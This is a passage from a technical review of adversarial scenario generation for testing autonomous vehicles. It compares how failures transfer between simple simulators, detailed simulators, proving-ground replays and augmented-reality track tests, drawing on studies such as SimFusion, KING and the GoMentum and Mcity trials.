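| CARS, simplified | 27.4% | 28 | 7 | 9 |
| STRIVE | 36.4% | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| SafeSim | 12.9% | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Bezier-CAT | 73.1% | 121 | 0 | 0 |

Bezier-CAT seems to be the second most productive method until the filter removes all 121 of its avoidable collisions.

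The filter also removes some attacks that are harsh but drivable. The lateral limit of 3 m/s² comes from a regulation on steering equipment, and a car on a dry road can corner much harder than that. The jerk limit is the rate at which the model driver in UN Regulation 157 builds up its braking. Jerk is also hard to measure. Calculating it from positions recorded ten times a second turns centimetre errors into an apparent jerk of around 20 m/s³, so the CARS researchers smoothed every path first.

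The limits also allow turns far tighter than a real car can make, because CARS lets the adversary choose its turn rate independently of its speed. At 2 m/s, for example, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² gives a turning radius of 1.3 metres. The kinematic bicycle model with a realistic steering limit would rule this out, so a good check needs both the geometry of the bicycle model and limits on acceleration.

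Even in a detailed simulator, the adversary will follow an impossible path if the tester sets its position at every step. To check whether the path is possible, the tester has to make the adversary drive it with simulated tyres and brakes, then measure how far it strays. Small errors can change the outcome. In the made-up cut-in at the original speeds, changing lane 0.3 seconds late shortens the gap from 22.5 to 19.5 metres, where the model driver would crash too.

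A restricted adversary can still cause almost as many collisions as an unrestricted one. *SaFeR* (2026) describes a generator with a constraint meant to leave the tested car a way out. Removing the constraint raised the collision rate from 76.1% to 82.7%, but lowered the share of solvable scenes from 86.5% to 52.7%.

### Whether the tested car still fails

In the SimFusion experiments, Sorokin and colleagues ran two driving stacks, each in a simple and a detailed simulator. Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, ran in its bundled simple simulator and in CARLA. FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran in CommonRoad, a simple two-dimensional simulator, and in BeamNG. Both stacks also run on real research vehicles. A genetic search, rather than a learned agent, set the parameters of each scene. Autoware Mini faced either a crossing pedestrian or a car cutting in, while FrenetiX changed lanes in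 highway traffic.

The two simulators' verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenes for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but most of these matches were passes. Only about ten of the 592 scenes failed in both simulators.

These tests counted more than collisions as failures. Autoware Mini failed if it was still moving within a metre of the pedestrian or, in a cut-in, if the time to collision fell below half a second. FrenetiX failed if it came within half a metre of another vehicle or ended more than 2 metres from its goal.

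Sorokin and colleagues then gave each search method the same amount of time and confirmed every reported failure in the detailed simulator. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per run, along with the number of tests. The last column is for SimFusion, which chooses a simulator for each scene.

| Scene | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
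| Crossing pedestrian | 17 in 663 tests | 76 in 360 tests | 247 in 410 tests |
| Cut-in | 0 in 613 tests | 129 in 320 tests | 177 in 305 tests |
| Highway lane change | 6 in 273 tests | 16 in 70 tests | 44 in 118 tests |

Over six runs, the search in the simple simulator tried 3,675 cut-ins and produced no confirmed failures, while about 40% of the cut-ins tried in the detailed simulator were failures. These totals don't show whether the simple simulator reported few failures or many that were not confirmed. The paper's figures also conflict on which kind of disagreement was more common among the 592 paired scenes.

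The cause is also uncertain, because moving Autoware Mini from the simple simulator to CARLA both replaced true positions with LiDAR perception and replaced the bicycle model with more detailed physics. Running CARLA's physics with true positions would help separate the two effects.

### Predicting when two simulators will agree

SimFusion uses a classifier trained on the paired scenes. The classifier uses settings such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance to estimate the probability that both simulators will produce the same verdict. If the probability is above 0.8, SimFusion runs the scene in the simple simulator. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. The result then guides the genetic search towards more dangerous scenes.

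SimFusion found the most failures for all three kinds of scene, with 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulator than a search that used only that simulator. Collecting the paired scenes for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours, but later searches can reuse the classifier.

The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was less impressive than these results, at between 0.75 and 0.87. If agreement is the positive class, always guessing "agree" would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX, given the overall agreement rates. So the F1 scores alone don't show that the classifier learned anything useful.

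A control experiment in which Sorokin and colleagues chose the simulator at random gives better evidence. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX, so the classifier does help. But these percentages imply that random choice found about 36 failures per run for FrenetiX, compared with 16 for the search in the detailed simulator alone. For both stacks, roughly 70% of SimFusion's gain over the detailed simulator seems to come from mixing the two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier.

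It is unclear why mixing helps so much. Speed can't be the main reason, because SimFusion ran slightly fewer cut-in tests than the search in the detailed simulator and still found more failures. Some of the additional failures are nearly repeats. In the pedestrian scenes, SimFusion covered 94% of the failure types, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone, but its failures were spread less evenly among those types.

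A pass in the simple simulator was weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier had chosen that simulator. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of these passes in the detailed simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenes and 16% of the FrenetiX scenes failed.

### Repairing a failure instead of replaying it

Cars that crash in a simple simulator may narrowly miss each other in a detailed one, even if a slightly different movement would still cause the crash. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) therefore uses the crash from the simple simulator as a starting point for more training in the detailed one. Its adversary learns by reinforcement learning, which SimFusion's search does not use.

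Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E$$

where $s$ is the state of the simulation, $a$ is the adversary's action and $E$ is the set of failures, such as collisions. The adversary receives a reward of $\log P(a \mid s)$ at each step, so unlikely actions cost more. If the run ends without a failure, it receives an infinitely large penalty.

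In the main example, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing as a rule-based car approaches at 11.2 m/s. The adversary controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements. Koren and colleagues adapt a failure to the detailed simulator with the backward algorithm, a method that learns a long task from its end to its beginning:

1. Train the adversary in the simple simulator until it causes a collision.
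2. Run the same actions in the detailed simulator and save the state at every step, whether or not they cause a collision.
3. Start new training runs about 10 steps before the end of that recording, so that the adversary has to learn only the last few actions.
4. When it causes a collision, move the starting point back 4 steps and continue training. If it reaches the training limit without a collision, move the starting point back anyway.
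5. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision, reject the original failure as an artefact of the simple simulator.

The adversary can depart from the recorded actions during this training, which lets it restore a failure that those actions no longer cause. It can start as an untrained network or keep what it learned in the simple simulator. The table shows how many simulation steps it needed to find a failure.

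| What the simple simulator lacks | Detailed steps, training from scratch | Detailed steps, repair by an untrained adversary | Detailed steps, repair by the trained adversary | Steps in the simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps (0.5 s instead of 0.1 s) | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Precise positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| A filter for noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
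| LiDAR-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

Even an untrained adversary needed 56% to 95% fewer steps in the detailed simulator. Keeping the earlier training reduced the number of steps further, but Koren and colleagues saw cases in which an untrained adversary found a failure and the trained one did not.

These savings exclude the steps run in the simple simulator. In the case without a noise filter, the untrained adversary saved 26,200 detailed steps but used 112,000 simple ones. This saves time overall only if a detailed step takes over four times as long as a simple one. The simple simulators in the SimFusion study were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones. The difference can be much larger, though. In DriveSim, Nvidia's detailed simulator, the method found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or nearly 9 seconds per step. Koren and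 colleagues didn't train an adversary from scratch in DriveSim for comparison.

None of the controlled comparisons tests the physical differences discussed above. The one that Koren and colleagues call "dynamics" only rounds positions, speeds and other values to one decimal place in the simple simulator. It doesn't change the brakes or tyres. Every case study also ended with a failure, so they don't show how reliably the method rejects artefacts.

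A repaired failure is weaker evidence of transfer than one that recurs on replay, because the adversary may have found a different fault, as it may have during AdvDiffuser's 90 steps of adaptation. The repaired failure does show that the detailed simulator has a failure near the original one. Koren and colleagues also acknowledge that starting from failures in the simplified simulator can steer the search away from failures that exist only in the detailed one.

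Later methods switch simulators during the search. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) presents a reinforcement-learning method that starts in the simplest simulator and switches to a more or less detailed one depending on how many samples it has of the situations it encounters. In *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri use a statistical model to choose both the next test and the simulator. Their method found failures about as well as a search in one simulator, with much less computation.

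### Using the bicycle model to aim an attack

A bicycle model can also help find attacks on policies that need a detailed simulator for their sensor data. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) uses one as a stand-in for CARLA's physics. Like Seyam and colleagues' attacks, KING is a gradient search rather than a learned agent. It repeatedly runs the scene and adjusts an adversary's steering and acceleration to bring the adversary closer to the tested car.

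An action $a$ affects the attack's cost $C$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dC}{da} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_{\text{adv}}}\frac{ds_{\text{adv}}}{da} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_{\text{test}}}\frac{ds_{\text{test}}}{da}$$

The term with $s_{\text{adv}}$ covers the adversary's own movement, which the bicycle equations give directly. The term with $s_{\text{test}}$ covers the tested car's reaction, and calculating it requires gradients through the driving policy and the renderer. KING drops this second term. The tested car still reacts in every run, but the search doesn't account for how its reaction will change.

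With three minutes of computing per scene, KING caused collisions in 82.5% of scenes against a policy that received true positions. Including the reaction term lowered this to 75.8%, because each step took longer. The best gradient-free method reached 68.3%.

Hanselmann and colleagues also attacked TransFuser, which uses cameras and LiDAR, and caused collisions in at least 80% of scenes. CARLA produced the sensor data, but all the cars still moved according to the bicycle equations. The result shows that the attack works with realistic sensor data, but it doesn't show whether the crashes would still happen under CARLA's physics. A rule-based driver with access to true positions couldn't solve about 20% of the scenes generated for each policy.

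Some indirect evidence suggests that the scenes remain useful under CARLA's own physics. Hanselmann and colleagues retrained the first policy on a mixture of attack scenes and ordinary driving, then tested it at junctions with CARLA's hand-written traffic. Its collision rate fell from 17.5% to 8.1%, compared with 19.5% after training on more ordinary driving alone.

The same experiment shows that the stored attacks were fragile. The original policy crashed in all the attack scenes set aside for testing, because the researchers had selected scenes in which it crashed. After more training on ordinary driving alone, it crashed in only 57% of them. It may have avoided the other crashes just by arriving at a different moment.

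### Training across varied dynamics

An adversary might depend less on one simulator if it were trained with varied brakes, tyres and road surfaces. So far, researchers seem to have tried this only when training driving policies.

Zhu and colleagues trained driving policies on other kinds of scene, then tested them at a lane closure that forced some cars to merge. Each test scene had twelve cars, none of them adversarial. They lowered the friction coefficient in the closing lane from 1 to 0.18. The share of cars that got past the closure without a crash or other violation fell by 57 percentage points for policies trained on normal roads, by 49 points for policies trained further on varied roads, and by 26 points for those that also received the friction and slope of the road ahead.

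Repeated training runs of the same method differed by more than this apparent benefit. Among the policies trained only on normal roads, the loss ranged from 21 to 90 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that with one policy per method, they could have got any ranking. The policies that received the friction data didn't slow down before the slippery patch. An experiment on adversaries would likewise need several training runs per method.

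*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) uses a learned model of vehicle dynamics in GPUDrive to bring detailed physics into fast training, then tests the resulting policies in BeamNG without further training. On a race track with patches of ice, policies trained with ice travelled further before spinning out than those trained without it, and the best completed 83.4% of the track. An adversary could be trained with the same kind of model and keep most of the speed of a simple simulator.

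Training with varied dynamics could also push the adversary towards unfair attacks. In the brake-delay example, the adversary trains against delays between 0 and 0.3 seconds, and a crash is certain across that range only if the tested car starts braking at a gap below 18.75 metres. The adversary may therefore learn to leave shorter gaps, which make a crash harder for even a careful driver to avoid. Rewarding only avoidable collisions during training would discourage this.

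## Physical tests on proving grounds

On a test track, the tested car uses its own brakes, tyres and computers, so the result no longer depends on how well a simulator models them. The adversary is harder to reproduce because driving a real car into an occupied one is too dangerous. Testers use a soft or virtual substitute instead, which changes what the adversary can do.

### Replaying an attack with a robot or a dummy

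In a physical replay, a robot carries a dummy along the stored path while the tested car drives towards it. The dummy may be an inflatable car or a jointed model of a pedestrian. The tested car and the road are real, and the car's cameras and LiDAR have to detect a solid object. As in any replay, the adversary can't react to the tested car.

A replay leaves little room for error. In the made-up cut-in at the original speeds, the collision is avoidable only if the gap is between about 21 and 24 metres. The tested car covers 1.5 metres in 0.05 seconds, so a robot that aims for a gap of 22.5 metres must stay within 0.05 seconds of its schedule.

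Steering errors also change the timing. If the robot moves sideways at 1 m/s and strays 0.1 metres from its path, it enters the tested car's lane 0.1 seconds early or late, and the gap changes by 1 metre.

The robot may also be too slow. If it can reach only 10 m/s, half the adversary's speed, the tester could halve the tested car's speed too. But at these speeds the avoidable collisions happen at gaps of about 8.8 to 10.3 metres, so a cut-in at 22.5 metres is harmless. The tester would have to work out a new attack, and a crash would no longer confirm the attack found in simulation.

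Someone may also stop the test early. *VP-AutoTest*, a 2025 description of a test platform, notes that a safety driver typically has to take over when the car shows signs of unsafe behaviour. The results of many road tests therefore don't show whether the car would have recovered. A soft target lets the test continue until the car stops or hits it.

### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum Station

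In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) recreated a simulated pedestrian scene at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They first built a digital copy of the site's urban zone from laser scans and photographs and loaded it into the LGSVL simulator.

They described the scene in Scenic, a programming language in which the author fixes some details and gives a probability distribution for the others. The tested car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. Three settings vary, each with a uniform distribution:

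- The pedestrian starts 7 to 15 seconds after the car does.
- The pedestrian walks 4 to 7 metres before stopping.
- The pause lasts 1 to 3 seconds.

A toolkit called VerifAI then looked for settings that break a safety rule, a process called falsification. The rule was that the centre of the car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. With $d(t)$ for that distance at time $t$, each run received the score

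$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 2.5$$

A negative score means the run was unsafe, and a score just above zero means it was nearly unsafe. VerifAI can use optimisation to search for low scores, but here it drew the settings at random, so the pedestrian's behaviour was neither learned nor optimised.

About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases broke the rule, and most of these lay in one cluster. Others had long start delays, which the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce, so Fremont and colleagues chose their unsafe cases from the main cluster. They took seven cases to the track: two unsafe ones, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two surrounded by other safe cases.

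The real car was a Lincoln MKZ with LiDAR and cameras. It ran version 3.5 of Apollo, an open-source driving stack, the newest version the car's hardware supported. A motor pulled a jointed pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform.

The team wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but the platform had no such trigger. Starting it by hand at an estimated distance was inaccurate, so they used a countdown that began when the car first moved, and someone started the dummy when the countdown ended. About eight people needed half a day to set everything up and another half-day to complete around 25 runs.

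The table shows the closest distances in the 23 runs that they report.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Nearly unsafe 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Nearly unsafe 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
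| Nearly unsafe 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The two cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and the five that were safe in simulation stayed safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). These are percentages of runs, although the paper's introduction describes them as percentages of test cases. Both unsafe cases and one of the safe cases failed at least once on the track.

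The simulation results helped predict the track results. Cases that failed in simulation also failed in 62.5% of their track runs, compared with 6.7% for cases that passed in simulation. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. This calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, but they are repeats of only seven cases.

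"Unsafe" here usually means that the car came too close to the pedestrian without hitting them. Only one run ended in a collision, the first run of the first unsafe case. Another broke the minimum-distance rule by 6 centimetres. The rule is stricter at the side of the car than at the front because it measures from the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre could therefore be 0.3 metres from the bumper or 1.45 metres from the door.

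Results varied a lot between repeated runs of the same case. In one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. One of the two safest cases came within 0.3 metres of breaking the rule. A tester who ran each case only once could have recorded from zero to three unsafe cases.

### Why the track runs differed from the simulation

Fremont and colleagues list possible causes of the differences but did not establish which ones mattered:

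- The car may have started in a slightly different place because of GPS error.
- The simulator may model the car's motion imperfectly, or the dummy may have started at the wrong moment.
- The simulated LiDAR and camera data differ from the real data.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which can change its timing.

A late start alone doesn't fully explain the spread, because even a one-second delay shifts the dummy by only 1 metre. But the delay could change whether Apollo waits for the dummy or goes first, which changes the closest distance by several metres.

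To remove the effect of the dummy's timing, the team measured when and how the dummy had moved in four track runs, put these values into the simulator, and simulated each run five times. Averaged over a whole run, the car's simulated and real paths still differed by 0.9 to 1.4 on a measure that combines metres and seconds. This gap was about four times the difference between repeated simulations, which was 0.2 to 0.4.

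Part of that gap came from differences between the simulated scene and the real one. Apollo failed to drive from the real car's starting position in the simulator, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

Fremont and colleagues could replay Apollo's recorded data when they looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. They attribute four to Apollo's planning, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The sixth run ended in a collision after Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. They present all of these explanations as hypotheses.

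These diagnoses somewhat weaken the 62.5% figure as evidence of transfer. The two unsafe runs of the first case used the same settings, but one was caused by a perception fault and the other by a planning fault. A simulated failure can therefore recur on the track for a different reason. To show that the same fault had carried over, the team would also have to diagnose the simulated failures and compare the causes.

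### Virtual traffic around a real car

In augmented-reality testing, the real car drives on an empty track while a simulator supplies the traffic. The car repeatedly reports its position, and the simulator moves a virtual copy of it to the same place. The virtual vehicles respond to that copy, and the simulator sends their new positions to the car's software, which steers and brakes the real car.

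When a real car drives among simulated vehicles, the adversary can react just as it does in simulation, and it needs no robot. A collision is only an overlap between two positions in the simulator, so the test can continue through a crash without damaging anything. But the car's software has to accept the virtual vehicles as real. Testers usually send the software their positions directly, which bypasses the car's sensors.

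An augmented-reality test that supplies true positions cannot reproduce many of the attacks described earlier. It could probably reproduce only five of Song and colleagues' 28 manoeuvres, the ones that exposed planning errors.

Communication delay is the other main source of error. In the system described below, the delay averaged 33 milliseconds, and a car at 30 m/s travels 1 metre in that time. The simulator may therefore place its copy of the car a metre too far back unless it corrects for the delay. In the cut-in, the tested car loses about 0.3 metres of gap if it receives news of the lane change 33 milliseconds late. The model driver's margin was 1.5 metres, so a delay of this size matters less than poor timing of the robot.

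### Learned adversaries against a real car

A University of Michigan team that included Shuo Feng used this arrangement to test a real car against learned adversaries. As in Feng and colleagues' earlier highway simulation, the traffic made adversarial moves only occasionally.

The adversary selects the most critical vehicle and its attacking move using a formula that measures how dangerous each situation is. Its neural network learns only the probability, between 0.1% and 99.9%, that the vehicle makes this move instead of driving normally.

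The team trained the network with dense reinforcement learning, which learns only from critical situations. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps from the training data. The team proved that leaving out these steps reduces the random variation in how training adjusts the network without changing the average direction of the adjustments. Michigan Engineering (2023) credits this focus on safety-critical data with making tests much cheaper.

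The reward is unusual for an adversary because it never rewards a crash. For one run $x$, with $C(x) = 1$ if the tested car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

$$r(x) = -\,C(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)$$

Here $W_\pi$ is the run's probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability with the adversary being trained. $W_b$ is the same ratio for the adversary that collects the training data. The penalty is large when a crash is much rarer with the adversary than its frequency in ordinary traffic warrants. The network therefore learns to produce many kinds of crash in roughly their natural proportions instead of repeating the easiest one. This makes the crash rate estimated through importance sampling more precise.

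An adversary that collects its own training data can exploit this reward. If it stops producing a certain kind of crash, it no longer receives the penalty for making that crash too rare. An adversary trained this way underestimated the crash rate. The team therefore collected the data with a separate, fixed adversary that attacks with a probability of 1% and otherwise behaves like ordinary traffic.

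Without retraining, the adversary also worked in simulation with a second model of the tested car. Tests using the adversary produced an accurate crash rate about 1,000 times faster than tests in ordinary traffic, compared with 2,100 times faster for the original model. This speed-up is the evidence of transfer, as in the overtaking tests with several surrogates.

### From simulation to two test tracks

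For the physical trials, the team trained adversaries in digital copies of two Michigan test sites: a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility, and Mcity, a 32-acre site with urban streets and roundabouts. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* reports that a $5 million grant paid for linking the Mcity track to a simulator and opening the combined facility to other researchers.

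The tested car was another Lincoln MKZ, this time running Autoware. It drove on the empty tracks and received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio. The team also drew these vehicles into the images from the car's front camera, but the car's software took their positions from the radio messages. The trials therefore tested whether the adversaries still worked against a real vehicle's planning, control and mechanical response, but not whether the car could detect another vehicle.

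The table shows how many tests it took to narrow the confidence interval to ±30% of the estimated crash rate.

| Test | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed with the adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated car, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
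| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Nobody drove 25 million tests in ordinary traffic. That number follows from the estimated crash rate $\mu$. With 90% confidence, the number of tests needed is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2 \frac{1}{\mu} \approx \frac{30}{\mu}$$

Working backwards gives estimated crash rates of about 1.2 per million tests on the highway track and 1.4 per million at Mcity. The same formula matches the simulated highway, where a crash rate of 0.158 per million gives the 190 million tests in the table.

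Even if every crash carried the same weight, reaching this precision would take at least 25 crashes in the 156 highway tests and 24 in the 117 tests at Mcity. Adversaries trained in simulation were therefore dangerous to a real car too. The team trained no adversary against the real car for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gain carried over from simulation.

The speed-ups on the tracks are much larger than in simulation, but transfer to a real car is unlikely to be the reason, because the track trials also used a simpler model of ordinary traffic, based on standard formulas for following a car and changing lanes. The team switched to it because they expected the detailed model used in the simulations to require around 10,000 laps even with the adversary, too many for a research group. The crash rates of 1.2 and 1.4 per million apply to this simplified traffic, so they don't estimate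 how often the car would crash on public roads.

A short series of tests can also miss failures, as in the earlier example with two types of scene. Suppose Autoware had another fault that caused one crash per million tests in ordinary traffic, and the danger formula didn't rate the situation as dangerous. The adversary would produce that situation no more often than ordinary traffic does. The chance of seeing this crash in 156 tests would be less than 1 in 6,000, and the estimated crash rate would be too low by almost half.

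The team sorted the crashes by type and severity rather than by whether a careful driver would have avoided them. They could test this with little extra work by running the UN Regulation 157 model against the virtual vehicles' paths, since every path is already in the simulator.

At GoMentum, Fremont and colleagues used a physical target that the car had to detect, but the target's movements weren't learned. The Michigan team's adversaries were learned and could react, but the car never had to detect them.

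### What a small car's sensors change

Experiments with small cars indicate how much an augmented-reality test may miss when it bypasses perception. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks. The obstacles were stationary, so the study contains no adversary. Its value is that the same driving systems faced the same layouts in four ways:

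- In full simulation, the car and its sensor data were both simulated.
- In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car drove, but all its sensor data came from the simulator.
- In mixed reality, the real car drove with its own sensor data, to which the simulator added virtual obstacles.
- In the real test, everything was physical.

One driving system was end-to-end and steered from camera images, while the other was a modular stack that detected obstacles with the depth sensor. Neither failed in an easy layout. The table shows how many runs in two harder settings ended in a crash or with the car off the track.

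| Driving system and setting | Real | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

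The simulator produced both false failures and false passes. The end-to-end system failed in simulation where the real car passed, probably because it had been trained only on real images and the simulated ones looked different. In the unfamiliar room, the simulated car passed every time and the real one always failed. Putting a real car in the loop did not help the end-to-end system, since the images still came from the simulator. Mixed reality matched the real car's number of failures in every setting.

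Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the modular stack the true positions of the obstacles and repeated the eight real runs. All eight succeeded, so perception errors had caused the four earlier failures. The Michigan car also received true positions, so an augmented-reality test of that kind would have missed all of the modular stack's failures.

Differences in how the simulated and real cars moved mattered less in this test than differences in what their sensors detected. Under the same commands, the simulated car turned left in a circle 45% smaller than the real car's. Yet their paths differed by only 0.25 metres when both received true obstacle positions, compared with 1.37 metres when they relied on their sensors. The driving system can correct its steering as it goes, but it can't avoid an obstacle it hasn't detected. The tyres were probably far from their limits at these low speeds,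 so the result may not apply to emergency braking in a full-size car.

Mixed reality seems well suited to testing a learned adversary without bypassing the sensors, provided the virtual vehicle appears in the right place. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the outlines of virtual and real obstacles in the camera image. The outlines matched well for one obstacle straight ahead, but with two obstacles placed to the sides, the overlap fell from 75% at a distance of 40 centimetres to 29% at 160. Errors were largest at the side of the image, where a car about to cut in would appear.

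### Faults that recur on a small track

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an earlier study with a larger set of comparisons, tested three lane-keeping networks on a one-sixteenth-scale physical car and on its digital twin. It applied blur, noise, simulated weather and other changes to the camera images, in 285 combinations of network and image change. The tests included no traffic.

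Simulated and physical runs received the same severity score in 58% of the combinations. The physical result was worse in 27%, and the simulated result was worse in 15%. These figures understate how useful the simulator was, because the score also depends on where on the track the car left the road, so two runs that both failed could count as a mismatch.

In the published counts, about nine in ten tests that failed in simulation also failed on the physical track, compared with 25 of the 86 (29%) that passed in simulation. Simulation therefore predicted fairly well which image changes would make the car fail, although many of those changes were probably severe enough to make it fail in any setting.

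Deliberately designed image patterns gave a different result. Of the 32 combinations in which such a pattern made the simulated car fail, 22 also made the physical car fail. The average hides large differences between the networks:

| Network | Failures in simulation | Failures on the physical track |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

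On DAVE-2 these attacks appeared to transfer perfectly from simulation, but on Chauffeur they appeared to work only in simulation, so testing either model alone would have been misleading. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and variation in real images make the patterns less effective.

The study also suggests a way to choose track tests when only a few can be run. Repeating only the simulated failures on the track would have missed the 25 tests that passed in simulation but failed physically. Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty about its steering in the simulated runs, and selected the passes with above-average uncertainty. This would have skipped 44 of the 86 physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. A tester with a set of learned attacks could use uncertainty in a similar way to choose which near misses to replay, if the driving policy gives a usable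 measure of it.

### Full-size tests of generated scenes in 2025

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test of a full-size automated vehicle on a closed road. The researchers staged two situations resembling scenes from their scenario generator and ran each 15 times at reduced speed. In one, a pedestrian suddenly came out from behind an obstruction, and the vehicle failed to react in time in 11 runs (73.3%). In the other, a scooter accelerated towards the vehicle as it turned left, and the vehicle failed to change its path in 9 runs (60%).

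The paper calls this definitive evidence that its scenes reveal physical risks rather than simulation artefacts. The vehicle, using real sensors, clearly had trouble with both situations. But the physical layouts were only similar to the generated ones, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction is hard for any driver. The test also included no ordinary version of each situation for comparison, such as a pedestrian who steps out a second earlier or from a slightly different place, so it is unclear whether the generator found a particular weakness or a type of situation that engineers would have tested anyway.

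Newer platforms could allow a closer match between simulation and track. In *MetAdv* (2025), a language model picks a road user to act as the adversary, and the program adds other vehicles on risky paths to make a collision more likely. The platform can run the scene in simulation or send its control commands to physical vehicles. In VP-AutoTest, reinforcement learning or game theory controls some of the background vehicles, which may respond to the tested car by overtaking aggressively, straddling two lanes or braking suddenly. These vehicles can be virtual or physical.

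A physical adversary that reacts to the tested car would also tolerate larger timing errors than one that replays a stored path. In the cut-in, a replaying robot has to keep within 0.05 seconds of its schedule, because the tested car approaches the planned spot at 30 m/s. A reactive robot drives ahead of the car at 20 m/s and waits for the right gap. The gap closes at only 10 m/s, so the robot can respond up to 0.15 seconds early or late and still produce an avoidable collision.
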